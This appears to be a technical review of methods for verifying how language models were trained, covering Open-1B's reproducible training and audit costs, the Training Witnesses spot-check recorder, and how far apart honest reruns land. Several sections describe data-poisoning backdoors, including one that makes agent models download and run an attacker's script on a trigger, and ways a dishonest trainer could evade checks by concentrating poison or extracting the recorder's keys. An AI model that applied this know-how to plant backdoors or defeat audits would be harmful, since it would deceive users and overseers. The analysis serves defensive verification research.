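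6. Apply the optimizer, hash the new state and compare the hash with the published one.

To average six values, an ordinary processor divides their sum by 6, whereas an NVIDIA GPU multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/6. With three significant digits, 5 ÷ 6 is 0.833, but 5 × 0.167 is 0.835. The cluster and the checker therefore both have to use multiplication.

The program adds each pair of gradient totals as soon as both are ready and moves waiting totals to disk, so the checker needs only two totals in memory for the final addition, rather than all 48 gradients.

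### The training run

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days, and the GPUs were training for 27.8 of them. The dataset holds about 450 billion tokens in 332 million documents, so the model saw no document twice.

Most of the matrix multiplications used 8-bit whole numbers, which made them easier to reproduce exactly. As in CertiSum, the GPU can add the products without rounding, so RepOps can use the fast matrix units. The total here is a 32-bit number, which can hold the sum of more than 130,000 of the largest products. In the backward pass of attention, the team used 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which can also be added without rounding.

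The 8-bit format used in training stores each weight as a whole number multiplied by a step size. Donaghy and colleagues at first let training adjust the step sizes, but after about 2,000 training steps these had drifted so far that gradients in the first part of the network became more than a thousand times too large for stable training. The team now recalculates each step size from the current weights at every training step, which adds about 2% to the training time. Switching off the 8-bit format would have added about 70%. Rounding up or down at random, a common remedy for instability in low-precision training, would have required adding RepOps' random-number method to the optimizer.

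### What exactness cost

The team also wrote a version of the model in ordinary PyTorch, the standard training software, and compared how many tokens per second the cluster could process:

| Software and number format | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
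| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

On one machine, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch in the same 16-bit format. Arun and colleagues reported a gap of only 67% for a model of similar size on an A100, but they compared RepOps with slower 32-bit software. Changing to 8 bits reduced the gap to 6.8 times on one machine and 5.2 times on six. Part of the drop from 6.8 to 5.2 occurred because PyTorch lost a larger share of its speed than RepOps did on the cluster's slow network, so a better network would probably widen the gap again.

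Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times relative to optimised PyTorch, excluding hashing. Hashing the training state took about 6 seconds per step however many machines they used. That was 4.9% of the step time on one machine but 21.4% on six, where the rest of the step was much quicker. With hashing included, the released set-up was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The same cluster could have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days without any of these measures.

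Some of this delay looks avoidable. The software copied the training state out of the GPUs to hash it, and the team expects hashing on the GPUs to remove nearly all of the delay. Hashing less often would also help. A checker who replays all 100 steps between two checkpoints would detect an alteration because the replay wouldn't reproduce the second checkpoint. The hashes in between are needed only to find the step where the alteration happened. The fixed-order addition across machines was also unusually slow on this cluster, because the method pairs machines and works best when their number is a power of two. In a separate test, it took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's library with two machines, 1.59 times with four and 3.54 times with six.

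The slowdown limited how much the team could train Open-1B. They compared it with OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens. OLMo averaged 61.5 across a standard set of ten tests, and Open-1B averaged 50.1. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, OLMo scored 67.5 and Open-1B 48.6. Open-1B did better on a few tests, including one of school science questions. The team attributes Open-1B's lower results to the smaller number of tokens. The 8-bit format may also have contributed, since Open-1B's training loss drifted about 0.2 from that of the 16-bit PyTorch version over the run.

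### How much work a complete audit takes

The batch size changed twice during training. Dividing the tokens in each stage by that stage's batch size gives a total number of steps that agrees with the 80,957 Donaghy and colleagues report. They give no replay times, but these can be estimated from their single-machine speed, which works out at about 5,260 tokens per second for each H100.

| Part of the run | Steps | Tokens per step | Estimated replay time per step on one H100 |
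|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 billion tokens | 1,272 | 3.1 million | 10 minutes |
| Next 356 billion | 75,446 | 4.7 million | 15 minutes |
| Last 40 billion | 4,239 | 9.4 million | 30 minutes |

Replaying the whole training run would take one H100 about 2.4 years, or roughly 21,000 GPU-hours. That is more than four times what training the model with ordinary software would have taken.

Checking a single step usually takes much longer than these figures suggest, because the checker needs the training state from just before that step. Gensyn published the state only once every 100 steps, so a volunteer has to start from the last published state and replay every step up to and including the one being checked. For a randomly chosen step, that means replaying about 50 steps on average, which takes half a day on an H100.

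It makes more sense to assign volunteers whole segments of 100 steps. There are 810 segments, the last with only 57 steps. A full segment would take an H100 about 26 hours on average, so 810 people with one H100 each could check the run in a little over a day, except that most segments near the end would take two days. Each volunteer would need to download the data for those steps and a training state of about 16 gigabytes (2 bytes for each weight and 8 for its optimizer values).

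Few volunteers own an H100. The team's efficiency figures imply that a step in the main part of the run takes about 53 quadrillion arithmetic operations. An ordinary processor doing a trillion per second would need 15 hours for one step and two months for a segment. People with such machines could realistically check only the first step or two after a checkpoint.

Somebody also has to coordinate the work. If 810 volunteers each picked a segment at random, many would choose the same ones and about 37% of the run would remain unchecked. Covering every segment this way would take about 5,900 picks on average. If a trainer had altered only one step, volunteers would need to check about 770 of the 810 segments to have a 95% chance of catching it.

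A volunteer could also claim to have done the work without doing it, by copying the correct hashes, which are public. Donaghy and colleagues describe no defence against this. An organiser could give each segment to two volunteers and ask both for a value that isn't public, such as a hash of the training state halfway through the segment mixed with a new random number. This check would still require the two volunteers to work independently.

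False reports of a match can leave gaps in coverage, but an honest volunteer can still find the problem later. False reports of a mismatch should do little harm, because anyone can re-run the disputed steps, and Verde, Gensyn's earlier dispute procedure, can narrow the disagreement to a single operation.

### Audits since the release

There is little sign that a collective audit has begun. In mid-November 2026, Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, did not list Open-1B among its recent news or latest research, and most items on the page were about prediction markets. A week later, Gensyn's documentation had no page about the model or its audit, and three earlier programmes that let the public take part in training were marked as paused. Neither the home page nor the documentation gave a count of audited steps. The release's audit app may keep its own tally, and people may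 have checked steps without announcing it.

The run provided some evidence that replay works. Engineering problems interrupted training several times, and each time the team restarted from the latest checkpoint. The cluster then repeated some steps it had already done, and the team used the hashes to check that the results were the same. This is a useful test of the data loader and the checkpoints, but it doesn't show that a laptop or an Apple GPU can reproduce the cluster's results. Donaghy and colleagues publish no results from single-device replays of the run.

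### What a complete match would establish

If honest volunteers replayed every segment and all of them matched, the declared data and code would account for every bit of the released weights. This is a much stronger result than an ordinary reproduction provides. In September 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues) described how a Google team retrained an open model with 7 billion weights on Google's own chips. The original and retrained models performed alike on data held back from training, but this comparison could easily have missed a narrow backdoor in the original. The team's software used up to 57.4% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with about 5% for Open-1B.

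Donaghy and colleagues go further and say an auditor could be certain which biases may be present in Open-1B. That seems too strong, since an exact match can't show what the model learned from its documents or whether anyone had poisoned them. A checker could look for additions by comparing the released dataset with the existing public collections it came from, since the team applied only a few simple filters. But this comparison wouldn't reveal poison that was already in those collections either.

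RepOps, Gensyn's library, is another weak point. Donaghy and colleagues call it proprietary, although they list it among the things they provide. A volunteer who uses it to check Gensyn's training run is like someone who rebuilds Thompson's compiler with the compiler Thompson supplied. Running the library on different hardware would expose a corrupted GPU or driver, but not a fault in the library itself.

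An independent version of RepOps would solve this. The team has published the order in which the cluster adds its gradients. To get the same bits, another group would also need the order of every sum inside the GPU routines and the exact rounding rules. If Gensyn published these as a specification, others could write their own library from it.

### The distance to larger models

Open-1B is tiny by current standards, even among open models. In the same month as Gensyn's release, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on 18 trillion tokens, for a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. Multiplying the weights in use by the number of tokens suggests that this run needs around 640 times as much computation as Open-1B. At Open-1B's replay speed, checking the whole run on one H100 would take about 1,500 years.

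The model also has to fit on the volunteers' machines, so spreading the work over more of them would not be enough. Open-1B's training state takes up 16 gigabytes, which a good consumer GPU can hold. At the same 10 bytes per weight, the larger model's training state would take up more than 5 terabytes. A volunteer could store that on a few disks and load it piece by piece, which would slow the replay further, but would have to download all of it before replaying a single step.

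## Training Witnesses: replaying one step in a hundred

Open-1B's developers trained about five times slower than usual so that other people's machines could reproduce their numbers. Liu and Sharma avoid most of that slowdown by replaying steps on the trainer's own machine. Their system, Witnesses, runs a recording program alongside the training code. The program logs every step, picks about one in a hundred at random, repeats it on the same GPUs, and compares the results. The outside checker only has to read the log, which takes one processor core and no GPU.

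The system is designed for machine-learning research, where reviewers rarely have the hardware to repeat a paper's training run. It needs far less computation than the methods described so far, but the trainer has physical control of the program meant to detect cheating.

### The chain of records

For each training step, the recorder does the following:

1. Before the step, it logs short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer values and the batch of data.
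2. After the step, it logs fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer values.
3. From these entries, the previous record and some secret values, it computes a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared step again from the old state. It then compares the weights' fingerprint, all the optimizer values and one randomly chosen weight with the results of the original step.

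The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard for the trainer to swap in other weights between steps. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, and the recorder signs each record with a key it uses only once. When the trainer saves a checkpoint for release, the recorder logs a hash of the whole file, so the released model has to match the log exactly, which SciCheck did not ensure.

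The recorder also measures the size of the compiled code for a training step, and a size limit stops the trainer from hiding a large amount of training text in the code.

The log contains a hash of each batch and of every fixed-length passage in it. Someone who suspects that a model was trained on a public test can hash the test questions and search the log for matches, even if the trainer keeps the data private. A failed search is weaker evidence, because changing one word in each passage would prevent a match. Privacy also limits what the log can reveal about backdoors. If a trainer honestly logs poisoned documents but never discloses them, every check will pass, and the checker will learn only that some of the data match no known collection.

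### How the weight fingerprint works

Hashing the full training state added about 6 seconds to each of Open-1B's steps. Training Witnesses saves time by shrinking the weights before hashing them. For each row of weights in the model, the recorder multiplies every weight by a fixed number and adds up the products to get a single number, called a projection. The recorder repeats this with several different sets of fixed numbers and hashes the projections.

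Suppose a row has only two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and the fixed numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The projection is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46. If the trainer raises the first weight by 0.1, the projection rises by 0.06. To hide the change, the trainer also has to lower the second weight by 0.075. Any change that leaves the projection the same therefore has to alter at least two weights.

Each additional projection adds an equation that a hidden change has to satisfy. Because the fixed numbers were drawn at random, the equations are almost certain to be independent, so a change that goes undetected by l projections must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row.

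To catch changes that the projections miss, the recorder compares one random weight when it replays a step. This will almost certainly reveal a change that affects nearly every weight, but has only a 1% chance of revealing one that affects 1% of the weights.

The projections are public, so a trainer could try to design changes that they would not detect. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, and the projections detected every altered model in their reported results.

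### What the proofs guarantee

Liu and Sharma prove two kinds of result. Completeness means that an honest trainer always passes:

Pr(accept | no bad steps, released model in the log) = 1

Soundness limits a cheat's chances of passing. Leaving out the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, it says:

Pr(accept | at least k bad steps) ≤ ε^k, where ε = 1 − p × g / N

Here p is the share of steps the recorder replays, N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights a hidden change could affect. A separate result shows that a released model missing from the log has a negligible chance of passing.

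The soundness limit is very weak for large models. Suppose a model has a billion weights and the recorder uses 20 projections per row, so g is 21. With 1% of steps replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching one bad step is 0.01 × 21 / 1,000,000,000, or about 2 in 10 billion. This worst case occurs when the trainer changes exactly 21 weights, which would probably achieve very little.

Training on undeclared data normally changes most of the weights and optimizer values, so a replay of that step would reveal it. If each step has a chance p of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one of k such steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Changes to a few per cent of the weights are harder to catch if a trainer designs them to escape the projections. Liu and Sharma made random changes in different parts of a model and found that the undetected ones barely affected its outputs, but a deliberate change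 of the same size could affect them more.

Completeness may also be less certain in practice. To save memory, the recorder doesn't keep a copy of the old weights, but recomputes them by subtracting the latest update from the new weights. Because of rounding, this may not restore the last digit of every weight, so the replay of an honest step could start from slightly different numbers. The completeness proof doesn't cover this case.

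### Overheads and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest test, they split a model with 2.02 billion weights across two H100 GPUs and replayed 1% of the steps. Training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much GPU memory. These figures come from 100 million tokens of training, about 0.25% of what a model of this size would get under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. They don't show how the system would perform on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

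Most of the extra time goes into copying the optimizer values out of the GPU and writing the log. The recorder copies the values at every step because whether a step must be replayed is known only afterwards. Liu and Sharma suggest copying them less often and, when a replay is due, re-running the steps since the last copy. For example, if copying takes a tenth as long as a training step, the best interval under their formula is about five steps. Copying and these re-runs would then add about 4% to the training time, compared with 10% for copying at every step.

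To test detection, they added undeclared data, removed declared data or replaced declared data with undeclared data, in varying amounts. The detection rates closely matched the spot-check formula, and detection was nearly certain at the amounts they considered enough for effective poisoning. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did much worse on added data, though the comparison apparently leaves out the replays that are also part of their protocol.

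In all these experiments, the altered data were spread evenly through the run. A trainer trying to avoid a spot check would concentrate them in as few steps as possible.

### Spread and gathered poison

Liu and Sharma base their estimate of effective poisoning on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016%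 of the largest model's training tokens.

In a long run, documents scattered at random will nearly all land in different steps. If 250 steps each contain one, a 1% check replays at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

If the trainer puts all 250 documents in one step, the probability is 1%.

Liu and Sharma argue that a trainer who kept restarting in the hope of a lucky draw would need about 100 complete runs. But a run with 250 altered steps would pass about once in 12 tries, and a run with one altered step would pass 99 times in 100, so their estimate is far too high for these cases. Their rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure is therefore essential, though it wouldn't stop a trainer who altered one step and passed at the first attempt.

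It is less clear whether poison would still work if it were concentrated in a few steps. Souly and colleagues tested this with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They trained saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on batches of 1,024 poisoned examples. The backdoor worked strongly after four such batches, whether the checkpoint came from early or late in the original training. A check that replays 1% of steps would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of those four.

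But four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, far more than 250. In related tests, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that the model has to go through several updates in a row to learn the behaviour. If so, 250 documents in a single batch may well fail, though nobody in these experiments tried it.

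They also tested whether the order of the data mattered when fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. With a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end of training were enough. These were mixed with an equal number of clean refusals in batches of 32, so they took up about seven steps. A check of 1% of steps would miss all seven 93% of the time. When the learning rate fell towards zero, as it often does at the end of training, poison placed there had little effect.

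A dishonest trainer can do more than Souly and colleagues' attacker, who could only supply data. The Witnesses log records the state before and after each step, but the recorder has to replay the step to check what happened in between. The trainer could run four poisoned batches, or four hundred, and log the result as one ordinary step, as in Berghoff's trick of hiding extra steps in a segment. Someone watching the log live might notice a long pause, but the protocol doesn't check timing. The log also contains only hashes of the projections, so it wouldn't show that the weights had moved unusually far. The chance of being caught would remain 1%.

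Later training might weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then finished the run on clean data. The German-switching behaviour faded slowly but didn't disappear. Further training on German questions with English answers removed it almost completely, but a developer who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't target it this way.

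More recent work shows that some backdoors survive ordinary post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into assistants that run commands on a user's computer. Poisoned documents in the pretraining data had taught the models to download and run an attacker's script when they encountered a trigger.

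The 4-billion-weight model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was file paths containing the word "anthropic". The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. It fell to 1.4%, in a single training run, when the rare string was kept but the poison was reduced to 2,500 documents.

A backdoor that survives post-training may therefore need far more than 250 documents. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, scattered at random. A 1% check would almost certainly find some of it. If the same poison were packed into batches as large as Open-1B's, it would fill about 21 steps, and the check would miss all of them 81% of the time. It is unknown whether the backdoor would still work with the poison packed this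 tightly.

### A guard on the trainer's own machine

All these odds assume that the recorder runs correctly on a machine that the trainer controls. In the practical version of Witnesses, the recorder's secret keys are held in a small obfuscated program, which is scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code for use elsewhere or change it without invalidating the log. Their soundness proofs assume a different version, in which the recorder produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for the practical version because it is faster.

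A trainer who extracted the secrets could defeat the spot check. After computing a dishonest step, the trainer could work out whether the recorder would replay it. In 99 cases out of 100 it wouldn't, and the trainer could go ahead. Otherwise, the trainer could change the batch slightly and try again. A trainer who also had the signing keys could just write a false log.

White-box cryptography hides keys in a program that an attacker can inspect, and it has a poor security record. In a series of public contests called WhibOx, designers submit programs with a hidden key and others try to extract it. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) reports that competitors broke all 94 programs submitted to the 2017 contest, which used a standard encryption method.

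The recorder has to sign records, so the later contests on digital signatures are a closer comparison. Attackers and designers from the 2021 contest describe their methods in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*. Competitors broke all 97 entries that year within two days. WhibOx (2024) set the same kind of task, and competitors broke all 47 entries, the strongest after almost five days. Contest entries had to follow rules on size and speed that don't apply to Witnesses, so these results don't prove that its recorder would fail. But they suggest that a determined trainer with weeks to study the program might be able to break it.

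In their own security test, Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, and asked it to produce a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. The strongest entry in the 2017 contest took 28 days to break, so an eight-hour test would have missed its weakness. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they did not carry out a full professional audit.

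The trainer could also attack the software around the obfuscated program. Parts of the recorder run in the same Python process as the trainer's code, which could try to replace the recorder's functions with altered ones. The recorder checks for such changes and blocks some risky operations, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as "best-effort". They also assume that the trainer has only an ordinary user's control of the training process, but a company that owns the machines could alter the GPU driver to return the recorded result whenever the recorder requests a replay.

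An outside checker could remove the need to trust the recorder by choosing the steps and replaying them on separate machines. The trainer would commit to each step, wait for the checker's draw, and send the full training state if the checker chose that step. At 14 bytes per weight, the state of the 2-billion-weight model takes about 28 gigabytes. A run of 100,000 steps would have about 1,000 replays, so the trainer would send about 28 terabytes. The checker would also have to deal with rounding differences between GPUs, which Witnesses avoids by replaying steps on the trainer's own GPUs.

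## How far apart two honest runs land

The schemes so far need something from inside the trainer's run, such as checkpoints or a log. A checker who has only the declared inputs and the released model could instead retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. Unless both sides used software like Open-1B's, the weights will not match. The checker then has to decide whether the two models differ by more than two honest runs would, which requires knowing how much honest runs differ.

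### 150 models and the jailbreaks that work on them

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this for safety behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. For each of its 25 pretraining datasets, it has three models with a billion weights that differ only in their seed. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

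Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate language model labelled every answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their rates across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means the two models' rates rise and fall exactly in step from prompt to prompt, and 0 means one model's rates don't help predict the other's. The correlation does not depend on how often each model refuses overall.

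Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this by measuring how well each model agrees with itself. They compare its rates in one half of the answers with those in the other half, and scale the result up to the full 20. This gives a reliability ρ for each model, and the corrected correlation is

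r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

In an early batch of 12 models, pairs from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.930, and the reliabilities were around 0.945. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives 0.984.

Across all 25 datasets, the corrected correlations were:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
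| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Most of the drop comes from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data as well adds little. The order was the same for every dataset. The large gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, which the researchers tested on one dataset.

The labelling model made many mistakes, nearly all of them labelling refusals as non-refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, while an audit with human labels suggested about 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. With these labels, pairs of models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than other pairs.

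### The same seed gives a different model

A checker would use the declared seed, not a new one. Chang and colleagues tested this case by pretraining one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. The starting weights matched the original's bit for bit, and the data came in the same order. Both reruns used the same GPUs and software versions, which differed from the original's.

After post-training, the original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844. On the same dataset, models with different seeds averaged 0.814 and models from one pretraining run averaged 0.985. Using the right seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two averages. Matching the hardware and software helped little, if at all, since the two reruns correlated at 0.851 with each other and at 0.839 and 0.842 with the original.

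On harmless prompts, the same-seed models agreed slightly less than models with different seeds. The researchers also trained two models that each combined one run's starting weights with another run's data order. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order brought no measurable benefit. These results all come from reruns on a single dataset, so the exact figures could differ on other data.

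A checker who looked only at ordinary measures would have concluded that the reruns had recreated the original. Their final losses on text held back from training were 2.649 and 2.652, against an average of 2.655 for the three original models on that dataset. On a set of ten benchmarks, they averaged 58.1% and 57.8%, against 57.9% for the originals.

### How a rounding difference grows

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs from the same weights on the same kind of GPU and compared them after every step. After the first step, the weights already differed by about 2.5 millionths of their overall size. After 100 steps they differed by about 2%, nearly 8,000 times as much. Two runs on the same machine drifted apart about as fast as runs on different machines. The researchers suspect the backward pass of attention but did not isolate the cause.

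By the end of the full run, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a model trained with a different seed. Jia and colleagues had found a similar figure, 95.5%, when they repeated the training of a small image classifier for Proof-of-Learning.

How little the two sets of weights had in common is easier to see from the angle between them. If each set is treated as an arrow and both arrows have length 1, the distance between their tips is

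√(2 − 2c)

where c, the cosine of the angle, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Unrelated weights should therefore be about 1.41 apart, and models with different seeds were 1.42 apart. The rerun and the original had a cosine of 0.11, which gives 1.33, close to the measured 1.34.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the hardware noise to see how training itself affects a small difference between models. They trained an image classifier, copied it at a chosen point, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies on identical batches with deterministic software. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a substantially different final model.

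Researchers tested whether two runs had reached different solutions by mixing the final models' weights in different proportions. If the mixtures have a much higher loss than the two models, a "barrier" separates the models and they count as different solutions. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not remove the barriers, which suggests the networks really had learned different things.

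The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. The distance between the copies also stopped growing exponentially. The opening steps therefore seem the hardest to repeat, and a checker can avoid them by starting from a later checkpoint.

Most of these results come from small image models, and the language models that Kwok and colleagues tested were less predictable. In some cases, a language model with more pretraining was more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using wider, shallower networks made the image classifiers more stable, but they were still sensitive to small changes early in training.

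### Equal scores, different behaviour

The reruns could match the original's test scores and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, because training is underspecified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training set-up underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data similar to the training data. These models may behave differently on other data. Similarly, someone who checks only that two numbers add up to 10 will accept 5 and 5 as well as 9 and 1.

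D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images.

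Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the images in the standard test and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

The same problem appeared in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions, and the differences in accuracy between skin types were larger in some copies than in others. If a checker found such a bias in a released model but not in the retrained one, that would not prove the trainer had tampered with anything.

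van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, looked for similar variation in language models. They studied 50 pretraining runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and got about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer about 62% of the time.

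Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training, although nobody had interfered with them. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a sudden change in loss is a reason to replay a segment, but it shouldn't count as proof of cheating because it can also happen in honest runs like these.

Honest runs in the jailbreak study also differed in which jailbreaks worked best on them. HarmBench, one of the study's sources of prompts, combines harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model with a different pretraining seed only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed changed. On about 0.2% of the prompts, or roughly seven out of 3,211, one model refused at least 90% of the time while another model trained on the same data refused at most 10% of the time.

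### Comparing one original with one rerun

The simplest comparison uses each model's average non-refusal rate over all the prompts. Chang and colleagues estimate that one model's average typically lies 3.44 percentage points (one standard deviation) from the average for its dataset. Most of this variation comes from the pretraining run (2.7 points) and the post-training seed (2.1 points).

If the trainer's model and the checker's model both vary in this way, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

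√(3.44² + 3.44²) ≈ 4.9 points

For a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. Two honest models would therefore differ by more than about 9.5 points (1.96 × 4.9) only 5% of the time. If the original complied with 53% of the jailbreak prompts and the rerun with 45%, the 8-point difference would not be significant. The estimate of 3.44 is uncertain, and its 95% interval corresponds to a threshold between 8.2 and 10.8 points.

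These figures come from models trained with different seeds. A rerun with the declared seed might land a little closer to the original on average, but nobody has trained enough same-seed copies to measure the spread.

A threshold of 9.5 points would usually miss even very large violations. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, about the same as the variation between models trained on one dataset. Assuming normal distributions, a trainer who secretly swapped one of these datasets for another would exceed the threshold only about 17% of the time.

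With only one rerun, comparing the models prompt by prompt would not solve this. Average correlations between models trained on the same data ranged from 0.773 to 0.839, depending on the dataset, and the overall average for models trained on different data was 0.779. A checker who got a correlation of 0.79 could not tell from it whether the two models were trained on the same data.

Chang and colleagues had to make this kind of judgement when they rebuilt DataDecide's training set-up. Before training their reruns, they tested the set-up on a smaller model with 150 million weights. They had decided in advance that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, should stay within 1% of the original's on 11 collections of text, and that they would stop and find the cause if it didn't. It differed by up to 4.7% during training and up to 2.0% at the end.

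They started another run with the same seed on their own machines. Over the steps they compared, their two runs differed by 2.6% to 15.6% on the worst collection. The first run had differed from the original by only 2.1% to 4.5%. The test therefore failed because the tolerance was too tight, not because the rebuilt set-up was faulty. A checker who had set a 1% tolerance without making a second run might have accused an honest trainer.

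They also found evidence about the inputs that did not depend on the final models matching. The declared seed reproduced the original's starting weights exactly. To check the order of the data, they used the same effect as Choi and colleagues' memorisation test. An early checkpoint predicted the batches that should have come just before it better than the batches that other orders would have put there. Both checks need checkpoints from early in the run, so they don't work if the trainer releases only the final weights.

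### More retrainings help up to a point

A checker who retrains the model several times gets a better estimate of what honest training produces. With m reruns, the difference between the released model and the reruns' average has a standard deviation of

3.44 × √(1 + 1/m)

The 1 under the square root stands for the released model, and extra reruns can't reduce it. Chang and colleagues calculate that three pretraining runs estimate a dataset's average with a standard error of 1.99 points, and that 12 runs bring the error to within 1 point. That helps with comparing datasets, but a checker has to judge one released model, which may have landed far from the average by chance. Even with unlimited reruns, the threshold would still be about 6.7 points (1.96 × 3.44).

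The checker may also not know the spread in advance, since 3.44 points applies only to these models and prompts. The checker then has to estimate both the spread and the average from the reruns, which requires a wider margin, based on the t distribution, when there are few reruns. The table shows the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level in each case. When the spread is estimated from the reruns, this threshold depends on how far apart they land, so the table assumes an estimate of 3.44 points. The compute figures use the study's times of about 745 hours on one H200 GPU for pretraining, 30 for post-training and 2 for testing.

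| Honest reruns | Threshold if the spread is known | Threshold if the reruns supply the spread | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 points | Impossible to estimate | 780 |
| 3 | 7.8 points | 17 points | 2,300 |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 8.2 points | 7,800 |

Larger models take much more compute. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which comes to about 15,300 GPU-hours, or 153,000 for all ten. Each model was trained on only 210 billion tokens, about half as many as the much smaller Open-1B.

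### What a comparison of finished models can detect

Comparing finished models works better for general ability. At the end of training, Madaan and colleagues' ten models averaged 70.1% on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible continuation, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. By the same calculation as before, a difference of more than about 0.33 points between two such models would be significant. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard deviation was 1.75 points, so the threshold would be 4.9.

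A trainer who skipped much of the training should therefore be easy to catch. Open-1B and OLMo 2 1B, which was trained for longer, differ by about 19 points on HellaSwag. That is far more than the variation between Madaan and colleagues' runs, though some of the difference may have causes other than the amount of training.

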